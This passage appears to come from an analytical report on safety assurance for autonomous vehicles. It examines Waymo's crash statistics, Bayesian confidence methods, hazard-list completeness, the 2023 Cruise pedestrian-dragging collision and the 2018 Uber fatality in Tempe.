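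An autonomous system's measured safety advantage depends heavily on the choice of human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains part of the gap. Geography probably explains most of the rest, because Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its taxis mostly drive. Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on both comparisons, by 90 per cent on one and 76 per cent on the other. Anyone who cites the 90 per cent figure in a safety case should explain why they chose that comparison.

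Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics object to Waymo comparing new, expensively equipped cars with old ones and with distracted drivers. They argue that the figures mainly reflect the benefit of automatic emergency braking. The best available answer is an insurance study over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90 per cent fewer than human drivers of recent cars with driver assistance (*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, 2026). The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference, although Waymo took part in the study. There is no comparable figure for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

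This is good evidence for the limited claim that Waymo's fleet has had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on surface streets in these five areas. Teoh and colleagues add that outperforming human drivers does not by itself make a deployment safe. Koopman complains, as Infobae also reports, that aggregate dashboards can give too little weight to unusual cases. A safety case has to support a claim about each hazard, but the fleet can have an excellent average over 271 million miles and still handle one rare situation badly.

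### Deaths, new cities and new software

Waymo does not report deaths as a separate category and considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. The human data in the IIHS study give a rough idea of how far short that mileage falls. Human drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, Waymo's 50 million miles up to 2024 would be expected to include 1.1 fatal crashes. There were none, but a fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have had a 33 per cent chance of the same result.

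A fleet that matched human drivers would be expected to have about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. One or none would be convincingly fewer, but such a fleet would have three or fewer about 15 per cent of the time, so three would not be convincing. Waymo's category of "serious injury or worse" contains three crashes, so between none and three were fatal, unless another went uncounted because of a missing police report. These figures therefore do not settle whether Waymo's fleet has fewer fatal crashes than human drivers would, though a separate count of fatal crashes from Waymo might help.

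When an autonomous fleet enters a new city, there is very little evidence at first about its severe crashes there. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in Atlanta, where a typical human driver would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have no such crashes over that distance 30 per cent of the time. Minor injuries are more common, so they provide evidence sooner. By the end of June, Waymo's rate of injury crashes in Atlanta was 87 per cent below the human rate. Results from other cities are a reason to expect similar results in the next one, but Teoh and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to future locations or to other companies.

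Waymo's record is weakest as evidence about new software, because it pools the miles from all releases. More than four fifths of those miles were driven after 2024, so the record mostly reflects recent versions, but the figures don't show the crash rate for any single version. Three serious crashes in 271 million miles is one per 90 million miles, or about one every five months at 4 million miles a week. If an update doubled that rate, there would be one about every 11 weeks, and Waymo might replace the update before anyone noticed the change.

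A much worse update would show up sooner. A release as dangerous as the average human driver would have a serious crash about every eight days, so four weeks without one would be good evidence that the release was safer than that. Waymo evaluates each candidate before release under its safety framework and safety case, and uses the crash record only as a later check on that process.

### Four ways in which good results miss the claim

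None of Waymo's five areas gets much snow, so its 271 million miles provide almost no support for a claim about driving on snow. Waymo's mix of roads also differs from that of human drivers. In the IIHS data, 48 per cent of Waymo's reportable crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes. Mileage by speed limit was not available, so Teoh and colleagues could not work out how much this difference affected the comparison. The shuttle's daytime tests are also unrepresentative. More tests in the wrong conditions lower the upper limit on failures only for those conditions.

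Simulation can supply conditions that are rare or too dangerous to stage. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* suggests that enough testing may be feasible where developers have high confidence that a simulation is realistic. For the shuttle, a simulator that assumes braking of 4 m/s² could run a million stops on leaves without hitting anyone. The 3/*n* rule would then put the collision rate below three in a million, but that bound would apply only if the real shuttle could brake that hard on leaves. Validation has to cover the behaviour in the claim. If the engineers compare simulated and real stops on dry asphalt, they can trust the simulator on dry asphalt, but they still have to test the real shuttle on leaves.

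Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and put its own software in one of the cars. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results give some evidence about how the software affects deaths, which Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to settle. But they depend on how the simulated people react when the Waymo car does something the original driver did not. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that such reconstructions depend on the model and may not be definitive. There seems to be no public case in which investigators traced a driverless crash to a misleading simulator, so how often simulators cause such failures is unknown.

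The best-known poor metric is the disengagement rate, which is how often a human test driver takes over from the software. Companies testing in public reported disengagements for years, but Zhao and colleagues call it wrong and potentially dangerous to treat the rate as a measure of safety. A company can lower it by telling its test drivers to intervene less. As the software improves, drivers may also trust it more, pay less attention and fail to take over when they should, which lowers the rate while making the car more dangerous.

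Crash counts can mislead too. Of the 736 crashes that Teoh and colleagues examined, 78 per cent were too minor for a reasonable person to report, so comparing raw totals would be unfair to the automated cars. Salako and Muhammad describe a subtler problem in assessing a monitor that decides whether a car should intervene. Their synthetic log of 50,000 decisions contains two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If intervention was necessary only 100 times, the monitor is right 99.992 per cent of the time but misses 2 per cent of the dangers. An assessor whose log records only "success" or "failure" cannot tell needless interventions from missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that even cautious analysis of such coarse data can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions.

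Test results from an earlier version of a system may not apply to the current one, even if the developer collected them properly. Waymo kept updating its software during the 51 months of road testing that Zhao and colleagues analysed, so the total mileage from that period comes from a series of different systems. After a fatal crash, a developer has to redesign the car, and the redesign may make the data that revealed the fault obsolete.

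Discarding all the old test miles after each software update would be too strict. Zhao and colleagues mention the argument that a simple safety subsystem, not the learned software, may determine how safe the car is overall. If that subsystem hasn't changed, its record may still count. But new software can get the car into kinds of trouble that the subsystem hasn't faced before and may not cope with. For example, the shuttle's simple distance sensor could have a perfect record partly because the old software always approached crossings slowly.

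### Adding what engineers knew before the test

When the target is very low, some of the confidence has to come from sources other than operation. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) notes that researchers made this point about civil aircraft in the 1990s. Bayesian statistics can combine these sources. The analyst starts with a prior, a distribution of belief over possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. If testing produces few or no failures, however, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and an analyst who picks a mathematically convenient one may be adding unjustified confidence.

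Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial description of the prior. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states an engineering goal *ε* for the failure rate and a confidence *θ* that the system already meets it. The assessor also sets a lower bound on the failure rate, since a car cannot fail less often than its tyres do. Infinitely many priors fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least support to the developer's claim.

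Suppose the claim is that the failure rate is at most *p*, a weaker target than *ε*. For a record with no failures, the least favourable prior puts probability *θ* exactly at the goal and the rest just above *p*. A vehicle barely bad enough to falsify the claim is the hardest to catch by testing. After *n* clean miles, confidence in the claim is at least

*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

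In their example, a company aims to make cars a hundred times safer than human drivers and is 90 per cent confident of having done so. It wants to claim only that they are at least as safe as human drivers, so *p* is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. After 69 million miles without a death, a car just worse than human drivers would have had a 47 per cent chance of such a record, and a car that met the goal would have had a 99 per cent chance. Confidence is then

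0.9 × 0.99 / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.47) = 0.95

The RAND method requires 275 million miles to reach 95 per cent confidence, although that figure doesn't mean the same thing as 95 per cent confidence in the Bayesian method. The Bayesian method requires 476 million miles if the company starts with only 10 per cent confidence in its goal.

The reduction in test driving in the first case is less impressive than it looks, because the company was already 90 per cent sure of something much stronger than the claim. The 69 million miles only halved its doubt. Most of the work now lies in justifying that 90 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the justification could come from simulation or from verifying simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning. If the simulator models wet leaves incorrectly, the prior will be wrong too, and a conservative calculation will not correct it.

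A strong prior also increases the number of test miles needed once failures occur. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* compares methods for a fleet that has had 43 fatalities and finds that the conservative method needs 10 to 20 times as many miles as the others. This is reasonable, since 43 deaths are hard to reconcile with a belief that the cars are probably a hundred times safer than human drivers.

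Developers also want to know what a clean record implies for the next stage of service. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, gives a formula for aircraft. Let *c* be the assessor's confidence that the system has no dangerous fault and *f* the probability of failure on one flight if it does have one. The chance of surviving *n* flights is

*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *f*)ⁿ

This never falls below *c*, however large *n* becomes. Nobody knows *f*, but Strigini and Povyakalo worked out the value that gives the worst prediction after some flights without failure. With *c* at 0.9, a fleet that has completed 1,000 flights without failure has at least a 97 per cent chance of completing another 1,000, and about a 93 per cent chance of completing another 9,000.

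Rushby uses this to explain how regulators can certify an aircraft after perhaps 1,000 test flights when its type may eventually make 100 million or more. On the first day, they need confidence only in the first six months of flying by a small fleet, not in the type's whole lifetime. Experience from those six months then supports confidence in the next six. Bishop and colleagues call this "confidence bootstrapping" and have a conservative Bayesian method for limiting the risk at each step. This gives the shuttle's staged deployment a mathematical basis, but a learned pedestrian detector certainly has faults, so the assessor cannot claim 90 per cent confidence that it has none. The assessor would have to make that claim about a simple backup instead, or claim that any faults are so unlikely to matter that the system behaves almost as if it had none.

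*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) extends the method to a car whose surroundings change. Its numerical example moves from winter to summer, with 90 per cent confidence that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand clean scenarios in winter are then equivalent to about 120 in summer. Adding them to 200 clean summer scenarios raises confidence in the claim from 84 to 90 per cent. Further winter driving adds almost nothing, because it does not remove the doubt about whether the seasons are comparable.

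Evidence therefore keeps roughly an eighth of its value even in this favourable direction. The shuttle has to go from summer to autumn, when its engineers have good reason to expect worse conditions, and the example gives no basis for counting summer evidence towards autumn. The example also assumes that the software stays the same, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave updates to future work.

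### Who would accept 3,000 clean encounters

People who hold any of the five positions on assurance deficits would reject daytime tests as evidence of how the system performs at night. They would disagree about how much the full set of 3,000 tests shows, especially if the developer updated the detector the following week.

York's researchers would let the developer argue the point, but the developer would have to explain why the volunteers resemble people on campus and why a 0.1 per cent limit is tolerable given the thermal camera. If the update changed only a few lines of code, the developer might reasonably say that another 3,000 encounters would not be worth running. Someone working with defeaters would write "unless the update changed what the detector misses" and treat the claim as unsupported until the developer answered the doubt or formally accepted it. Rerunning the hardest 300 encounters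 might satisfy both approaches, though by itself it would support a limit of only 1 per cent, not 0.1 per cent.

Supporters of calculation are the most willing to give old evidence partial credit, because they have a formula for it. They could then carry the result up through the rest of the argument. But they have to defend their value of *θ*, and an assessor who wouldn't believe "the detector is very good" may accept "*θ* = 0.9" too easily.

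The empirical camp would care less about the exact limit on the first day, because a small, slow fleet can start with weaker evidence as long as the operator keeps counting failures and stops the fleet if there are too many.

Leveson's objection applies to anyone's test figures, because somebody has to decide which encounters count. If the detector misses a volunteer on encounter 2,400, a team that expects it to pass may conclude that the volunteer was standing in the wrong place and exclude the result. A sensible precaution is to fix the number of encounters, the reasons for excluding one and the value of *θ* before the test starts, and to have an outsider apply the rules.

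Better records would settle part of the dispute. Waymo is the only operator of such vehicles that publishes mileage in enough detail for Teoh and colleagues to calculate crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports crashes to the federal government, but it can compare only the mix of crash types, not their rates. Teoh and colleagues want companies to be required to report monthly mileage by location and by whether the car was driverless. Mileage by software version, weather and light, and a separate count of deaths, would be at least as useful.

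The harder disagreement is over how much weight to give a developer's confidence before deployment, and more miles of driving alone won't resolve it. To resolve it, developers would have to record, before each release, the failure rate their simulations predict and how confident they are of meeting it. After some dozens of releases, anyone could check whether predictions made with 90 per cent confidence came true about nine times in ten. If they did, assessors could accept such confidence in place of a good deal of driving. If the figure were closer to six in ten, the company in the example by Zhao and colleagues would need about 235 million miles without a death instead of 69 million.

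## Whether a breakdown into sub-claims can be shown to be complete

Test results and failure rates only help with claims that somebody has written down. The engineers of a driverless shuttle could know exactly how often its detector misses a pedestrian and still have no claim, and so no test, about a coat caught in the door. Someone also has to show that the sub-claims together are enough to establish the claim above them. People disagree about whether this is possible for a machine that operates among the public, and about what a regulator should accept if it isn't.

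### Breakdowns that a reviewer can check

A breakdown is complete if the claim cannot be false while all its sub-claims are true. To test this, a reviewer tries to describe a situation in which every sub-claim is true but someone still gets hurt. For some breakdowns, it is easy to check that no sub-claim is missing.

An author might divide a shuttle's day into standing at a stop, pulling away, driving, braking and standing in the depot. The reviewer only has to check that each period begins when the previous one ends. A division into opposites, such as day and night, is just as easy to check if the author defines dusk. If the breakdown is by component, the reviewer can check it against the parts list.

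Besides a full parts list, Bloomfield and Rushby require the author to show that the claim "distributes" over the components. The claim that the shuttle contains no asbestos distributes, because if no component contains asbestos, neither does the shuttle. The claim that the shuttle is safe does not distribute, because the detector, computer and brakes can all meet their specifications and the shuttle may still hit someone if the computer waits for a second sighting before it brakes. The author therefore needs further sub-claims about how the parts interact.

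Hazards also interact, as the shuttle's hill and wet leaves did. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want the side-claim about the hazard list to cover combinations as well as single hazards. Forty hazards form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, so no team will examine every combination in detail.

"All identified hazards are under control" is a much weaker statement than it sounds, because it covers only the hazards on a list. Deleting a hazard from the list makes the statement easier to support, and an empty list makes it trivially true. In his insulin pump example, Hawkins argues over "identified credible hazards", which also excludes any hazard that somebody thought of but didn't believe could happen. His search for challenges is meant to recover the hazards that were missed or dismissed.

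Many lists of sub-claims also leave out the period after a collision. Grouping the claims into before, during and after a collision would make that omission obvious, because the last group would be empty. In San Francisco in 2023, a driverless taxi hit a pedestrian and made her injuries worse in the seconds that followed.

### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

At about 9:29 pm, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light changed, both drove towards the crossing on the far side of the junction. A pedestrian stepped onto that crossing against her signal, walked across the robotaxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. Time zero in the table is when the robotaxi touched her.

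| Time in seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 21.7 mph without braking; the robotaxi is travelling at 17.6 mph in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet from the point of contact |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a collision on its side |
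| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over and drags her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect while it is still moving |
| 5.8 | The software detects that one rear wheel is out of step with the others and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi comes to rest with her still underneath |

Most of these details come from a regulatory filing by Cruise (2024), which includes a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a root-cause analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Neither firm was independent of Cruise. Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and GM, as Smith (2024) notes in a piece for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Cruise also hired Exponent and supplied its data, and large parts of the published analysis are blacked out. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*,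 combines the timelines from both reports and recommends assuming that they present Cruise as favourably as possible. The findings that embarrass Cruise are therefore probably the most reliable.

Exponent traces the dragging to an error about where the impact occurred. The software estimated the point of impact from its tracking data, but just before contact the laser sensors detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, and the software placed her beside the car. The robotaxi was programmed to make an emergency stop and stay in place after a frontal collision, but to pull over in the outermost lane after a side collision. It was already in that lane, but a mislabelled lane edge in its map kept the software from accepting its position as a stopping place. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

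The firm's account of the initial contact is less convincing. Exponent concludes that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. But it also calculates that a command to brake 0.78 seconds before contact would have avoided her, and the Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds before that. Perhaps a redacted passage reconciles the two statements. On Exponent's figures, a human driver would have needed at least 3.1 seconds to react and brake, so a person would probably have hit her too, though an attentive one would then have got out to look.

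### A reconstruction of the missing sub-claim

Cruise's safety case was not public, and both firms excluded Cruise's wider safety processes from their reviews. The following argument therefore reconstructs what a safety case would have needed, based on how the robotaxi behaved. Suppose the claim is that the robotaxi does not make anyone's injuries worse after a collision.

| Sub-claim needed | What happened on 2 October |
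|---|---|
| The robotaxi detects that it has hit something | It did |
| It works out where on the car the impact was | It reported a side impact instead of a frontal one |
| It chooses the response intended for that location | It did, for the wrong location |
| Its map shows where it may stop | The map was wrong |
| Nobody is under the car or against it when it moves again | There is no sign that the software required this |
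| Remote staff have looked at the scene before it moves again | It moved 0.05 seconds after stopping |

An argument with only the sub-claims in the first four rows might have looked sensible. The software sorted impacts into front, rear, left and right, which looks exhaustive because it covers the car's whole outline but omits the possibility that a person is underneath. The place where the car hit someone also doesn't reliably show where they are two seconds later.

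Two of the first four sub-claims were false that night, and the robotaxi would have stayed put if all four had been true. The breakdown would still have been incomplete. Suppose a robotaxi in an inner lane hits someone on its left side, and the person falls under the rear wheels. The robotaxi correctly identifies a side impact, consults a correct map and pulls over, dragging the person along. The claim above the four sub-claims is then false even though all four are true.

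The robotaxi was programmed to pull over because a car stopped in traffic is also dangerous. Koopman suggests that the heavy criticism of robotaxis for blocking streets in San Francisco may have influenced the design. The safeguard against one hazard thus caused another. In a safety case that dealt with each hazard separately, the author could have listed the pullover as a safeguard under "stranded in traffic" without considering it under "injured pedestrian".

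The dragging ended partly by luck. The pedestrian's legs made a wheel slip, and the mismatch between the wheels triggered a monitor meant to detect malfunctions. Otherwise, the robotaxi might have continued for up to 100 feet. A safety case for the original design would probably not have included this protection, since nobody had designed it for trapped pedestrians.

It is unclear from the published material whether Cruise had overlooked this hazard or had considered it too unlikely. According to Quinn Emanuel, the chief executive reportedly called the accident an "edge case", and it was Cruise's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. It is not hard to foresee that a person may be under a car that has just hit them, even though nobody could be expected to foresee the whole sequence, with a second car, a pedestrian thrown sideways and a wrong map. A list of hazards is more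 likely to be complete if it contains general situations like this one rather than every sequence of events that could lead to them.

### Methods for finding what is missing

A team could have found this gap with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the guideword method that the York researchers adapted for safety arguments. The design intention would be "after a collision, the car moves to the edge of the road". Applying the guideword "other than", the team might consider that the car moves with a person underneath. Applying "early", they might consider that it moves before anybody has looked.

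With STPA, Leveson's method, the team would have asked when the command to pull over is hazardous and how the controller's model of the world could be wrong. These questions closely fit the false side impact. Older methods focus on failures. In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each component can fail and trace the consequences. In a fault-tree analysis, they start with an accident and work back to the failures that could cause it. Exponent found nothing broken in the robotaxi, so a team that listed only broken parts would have missed the dragging. A more careful team might have included "reports the wrong side" as a failure of the collision detector.

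All of this is easy to see after the accident. Controlled comparisons are more informative, but few exist and their results differ.

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2016), 21 bachelor's and master's students applied fault trees, FMEA and STPA to three systems (train doors, anti-lock brakes and traffic collision avoidance). With STPA, the students covered more distinct software safety requirements than with either older method, but they needed more time. The methods did not differ significantly in how easy they were to understand or use. The extra time may explain part of STPA's advantage, and students with little or no experience may not be typical of engineers who have used fault trees for many years.

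Sulaman, Beer and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA on a car's forward collision avoidance system and found that the two methods produced similar results. They took the STPA results from an earlier study, *Hazard Analysis Using STPA* (Sulaman, 2014). If the analysts remembered hazards from the first analysis when they did the second, the methods would look more alike than they are.

For systems made up of several interacting software-intensive parts, *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favours STPA over functional hazard analysis, which starts from what a system is supposed to do. Zio (2022), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, judges the methods with a technology acceptance model, using automatic emergency braking as the example. (FRAM analyses how ordinary variations in a system's functions can reinforce one another.)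 A technology acceptance model is suited to predicting whether engineers will adopt a method, not whether they will miss fewer hazards with it.

STPA has the better results overall, but this evidence can't show that an STPA hazard list is complete. Researchers can count the hazards each method finds, but nobody has a full list for a real braking system, so they can't tell whether both methods missed the same one.

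Developers of autonomous vehicles can also look for missing sub-claims by comparing the vehicle with the human driver it replaces, a comparison that developers of new machines often lack. Holloway and Johnson, in *Reducing Our Ignorance*, describe a common way to show that a replacement is at least as safe as the old system, which is to show that it controls every hazard the old system controlled and introduces no new hazard without adequate control. They warn that the comparison is less useful when the replacement is very different, but it can still reveal omissions. A driver who feels a bump gets out and checks, and a campus bus driver glances at the door before pulling away. A specification for steering and braking may include neither action, so an engineer who replaces only those functions removes these safeguards without noticing.

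### Known and unknown scenarios

Scenario catalogues describe driving situations, such as a child running out between parked cars. Developers compile them from crash records, test drives and expert judgement, then run each scenario in simulation or on a track. They can measure what share of the catalogue they have tested, but they can't measure how many real situations it leaves out. For example, if every scenario ends at the moment of impact, a car could pass them all and still drag a person after a collision.

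ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken. Koopman cites it for the term "functional insufficiencies", which refers to cases where a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough. The standard sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous, so the shuttle's scenarios fall into four groups.

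| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Wet leaves, once engineers have tested the brakes on them | Braking on dry asphalt |
| Unknown | The trapped coat, before anybody thinks of it | A harmless situation that nobody has considered |

Developers reduce the number of known hazardous scenarios by changing the design or restricting where the vehicle operates. They search for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and driving. The standard requires them to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low, not to find every unknown hazardous scenario. To make that argument, a developer needs some idea of how much remains unknown.

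### Estimating what has not yet appeared

Statisticians have a method for part of this problem. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the basic idea to Alan Turing. Suppose the shuttle's operator has recorded 5,000 unusual events, such as a dog on the road or a bag against the door, and sorted them into types. Forty types have occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next event will be of a new type is

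40 / 5,000 = 0.008, or 0.8 per cent

To see why, imagine removing each event from the record in turn and checking whether its type appears among the other 4,999. For 40 of the 5,000 events it doesn't, so each of those would have been new if it had come last. The algebra gives the same answer. If events of type *i* occur with probability *pᵢ*, the expected share of future events whose types are still missing after *n* events is

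Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ

The expected number of types seen exactly once, divided by *n*, is

Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹

The two expressions differ only in whether the record contains *n* events or *n* − 1, which makes almost no difference when *n* is 5,000.

The operator should therefore expect about eight of the next 1,000 events to be of types not in the record. Because the count of 40 is subject to chance variation, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.1 per cent. This estimate is more useful than a team's feeling that it has run out of ideas, and the operator can check it against the next 1,000 events.

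The estimate assumes that events occur independently and that the mix of events stays the same. But a single storm may cause thirty related events, and a record that ends in September can't be used to predict how many new types of event fallen leaves will cause in October. A new software release can also create new types.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as a type. If the operator sorts everything into "door", "road" and "passenger", no type will have occurred only once, and the estimate will be zero. If the operator distinguishes events by details such as coat colour and the minute of the day, nearly every event will be unique and the estimate will approach 100 per cent. A reasonable rule, fixed before counting starts, would be to assign two events to the same type if the same safeguard protects against both.

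The events must also be recorded correctly. Cruise's software registered the collision as a side impact, so an automatic log based on that label would have classified the dragging as a familiar type of event. The record also omits events that nobody reports, such as when a passenger pulls a caught sleeve free and doesn't complain.

Even a correct estimate measures only how frequent the unseen types are, not how severe. The 0.8 per cent could consist entirely of harmless events, such as new kinds of dropped umbrella, or it could include one that kills someone. A type that accounts for one event in 100,000 has a 95 per cent chance of being absent from a record of 5,000. An operator can learn from a high estimate that the search is far from finished, but a low estimate is weak evidence that no rare and serious hazard remains.

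### How to act on an unfinished list

Researchers at York would accept an incomplete list if the developer explained why the remaining doubt was tolerable. But a team that thinks a trapped pedestrian is too far-fetched to include can write a fluent justification for leaving it out. Koopman warns developers not to let their own sense of what is reasonable override methodical safety engineering.

Bloomfield and Rushby require more of the argument itself. An author who suspects an omission can add an unsupported sub-claim marked "possibly missing", but must remove it or replace it with the real one before the case is complete. For the side-claim about hazards, however, they would accept evidence that a competent team diligently applied a well-accepted method. They would judge a hazard analysis by the method's historical record, its rationale and the care taken, not by how many hazards it finds.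 This is reasonable, but it makes a step they call deductive depend on evidence that a good process probably found everything. The existing comparisons do not yet provide much of a historical record.

The Good–Turing estimate at least gives people who want to calculate confidence a number based on data. But it estimates the probability that the next event will be new, not the probability that the top claim is false, so an analyst who entered 0.8 per cent as the doubt about the hazard list would be confusing the two.

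The empirical camp would treat every new type of event as a defect in the safety case and restrict operation until engineers understood it. At Cruise, engineering and safety staff asked the day after the collision whether to ground the fleet until the cars were better at detecting pedestrians underneath or very close to them. Quinn Emanuel reports that the chief executive and chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify grounding the fleet. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles a month later. Leveson's supporters would have wanted engineers to ask about people under the car during design, when the answer could still have changed how the car responded to a collision.

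All five could probably agree on a safeguard that doesn't need a complete list. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that the robotaxi could have waited for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds, so the wait need not have been long. Under this rule, the car would stay still after a collision unless someone had confirmed that it was safe to move. The safety case's author could then divide the argument into cases where someone has confirmed this and cases where nobody has, which is exhaustive by definition.

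Two claims still need support: that the person who gives confirmation can see enough, and that staying still is safer than moving in nearly every other case. A car stopped on a railway crossing is an exception, and a stopped car can also block an ambulance. But the list of places where standing still is dangerous is much shorter than the list of ways a person can end up under a car. A sensor that detects anything pulling on the shuttle's door is the same kind of safeguard.

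Where no such default exists, the dispute depends largely on how good the search methods are, which researchers could measure. Holloway and Johnson call for retrospective studies of safety methods as engineers actually use them. A researcher could collect designs of systems that later had accidents, give teams unfamiliar with those accidents only what was known beforehand, and count how often they identified the hazard that caused each one. If STPA teams found nine such hazards in ten, a diligent STPA analysis would be reasonable support for a hazard list. If they found four in ten, regulators should put more weight on cautious defaults and slow deployment.

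Holloway and Johnson also want to remove legal and business barriers to sharing safety information and to make safety arguments for public systems available. Without Cruise's safety case, for example, outsiders can't tell whether its hazard list omitted a person under the car, or included that hazard but somebody marked it as not credible. They therefore can't tell whether other companies need a better search for hazards or a different person to judge which hazards are credible.

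## Whether violated assumptions are found before they cause harm

A robotaxi that waits for a remote employee to confirm that it may move does not need a complete list of hazards, but it depends on an employee being free to answer, looking at the right thing and judging it correctly. Like the shuttle's braking figure, these assumptions can be true at first and false a few months later.

As with Cruise, outsiders usually have to reconstruct an assumption from how a vehicle behaved and what investigators later found. A false assumption can go uncorrected because nobody wrote it down, nobody checked it, or people checked it but responded too slowly.

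### The operator in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving software killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lights, but no crossing at that spot. The Uber employee behind the wheel, who was there to take over in an emergency, was streaming a television show on her phone.

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Uber's emergency plan assumed that an attentive operator would recognise a hazard and take control in time. The assumption about timing was sound, since NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, which was probably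 enough to avoid or soften the collision.

Uber had evidence that the first half was weak. It had banned phones and told operators to keep their hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake. It also filmed them, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine.

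In a safety case, those 18 violations would have been evidence against the claim that operators watch the road, but Uber treated them as individual misconduct. It also kept no record of how many spot-checks it made, so nobody could calculate whether the violation rate was fairly reassuring (say, 18 in 20,000) or alarming (say, 18 in 60).

On the night of the crash, the operator spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, once for 26.5 seconds. A supervisor who checked ten random moments of that trip would, on average, have seen her looking down in about three of them. Investigators found no evidence that Uber had ever reviewed a video of her.

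People watch a machine less carefully as it fails less often, so a check of operators' attention in the first month of testing is a poor guide to their attention in the tenth. The operator in the Uber crash had already completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more test cars.

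### What the software did with a pedestrian

The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. To predict where an object would go, the software assigned it a likely goal, such as following its lane, but it assigned none to pedestrians away from a crossing. It could still predict these pedestrians' paths from their movement, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It never classified this woman as one, and instead switched several times between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". With each switch, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new, stationary object.

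The software did not determine that the car was about to hit the woman until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then withheld braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently, and it expected the operator to take over during that second. The software did not alert the operator when the pause began. By the time it ended, the hardest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent a collision. For such cases, Uber had programmed the car only to slow gently and sound an alarm. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

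The 4.4 seconds of misclassification affected the outcome far more than the one-second pause. Removing the pause alone would not have reduced the impact speed much, because Uber also limited how abruptly the brakes could come on. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed to between 30 and 35 mph within that limit, or to between 20 and 25 mph within the looser limit Uber adopted after the crash.

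Uber's staff knew that people cross roads away from crossings. Operators told investigators that they met such pedestrians, and the training course included dummies that stepped into the road. The test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Yet the people who wrote the software's path predictions had not included this kind of crossing as a possible goal for pedestrians.

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber had switched off because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brake module could not rank commands from both. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and came from the manufacturer, but a British test centre reached a similar result with a real car and a dummy.

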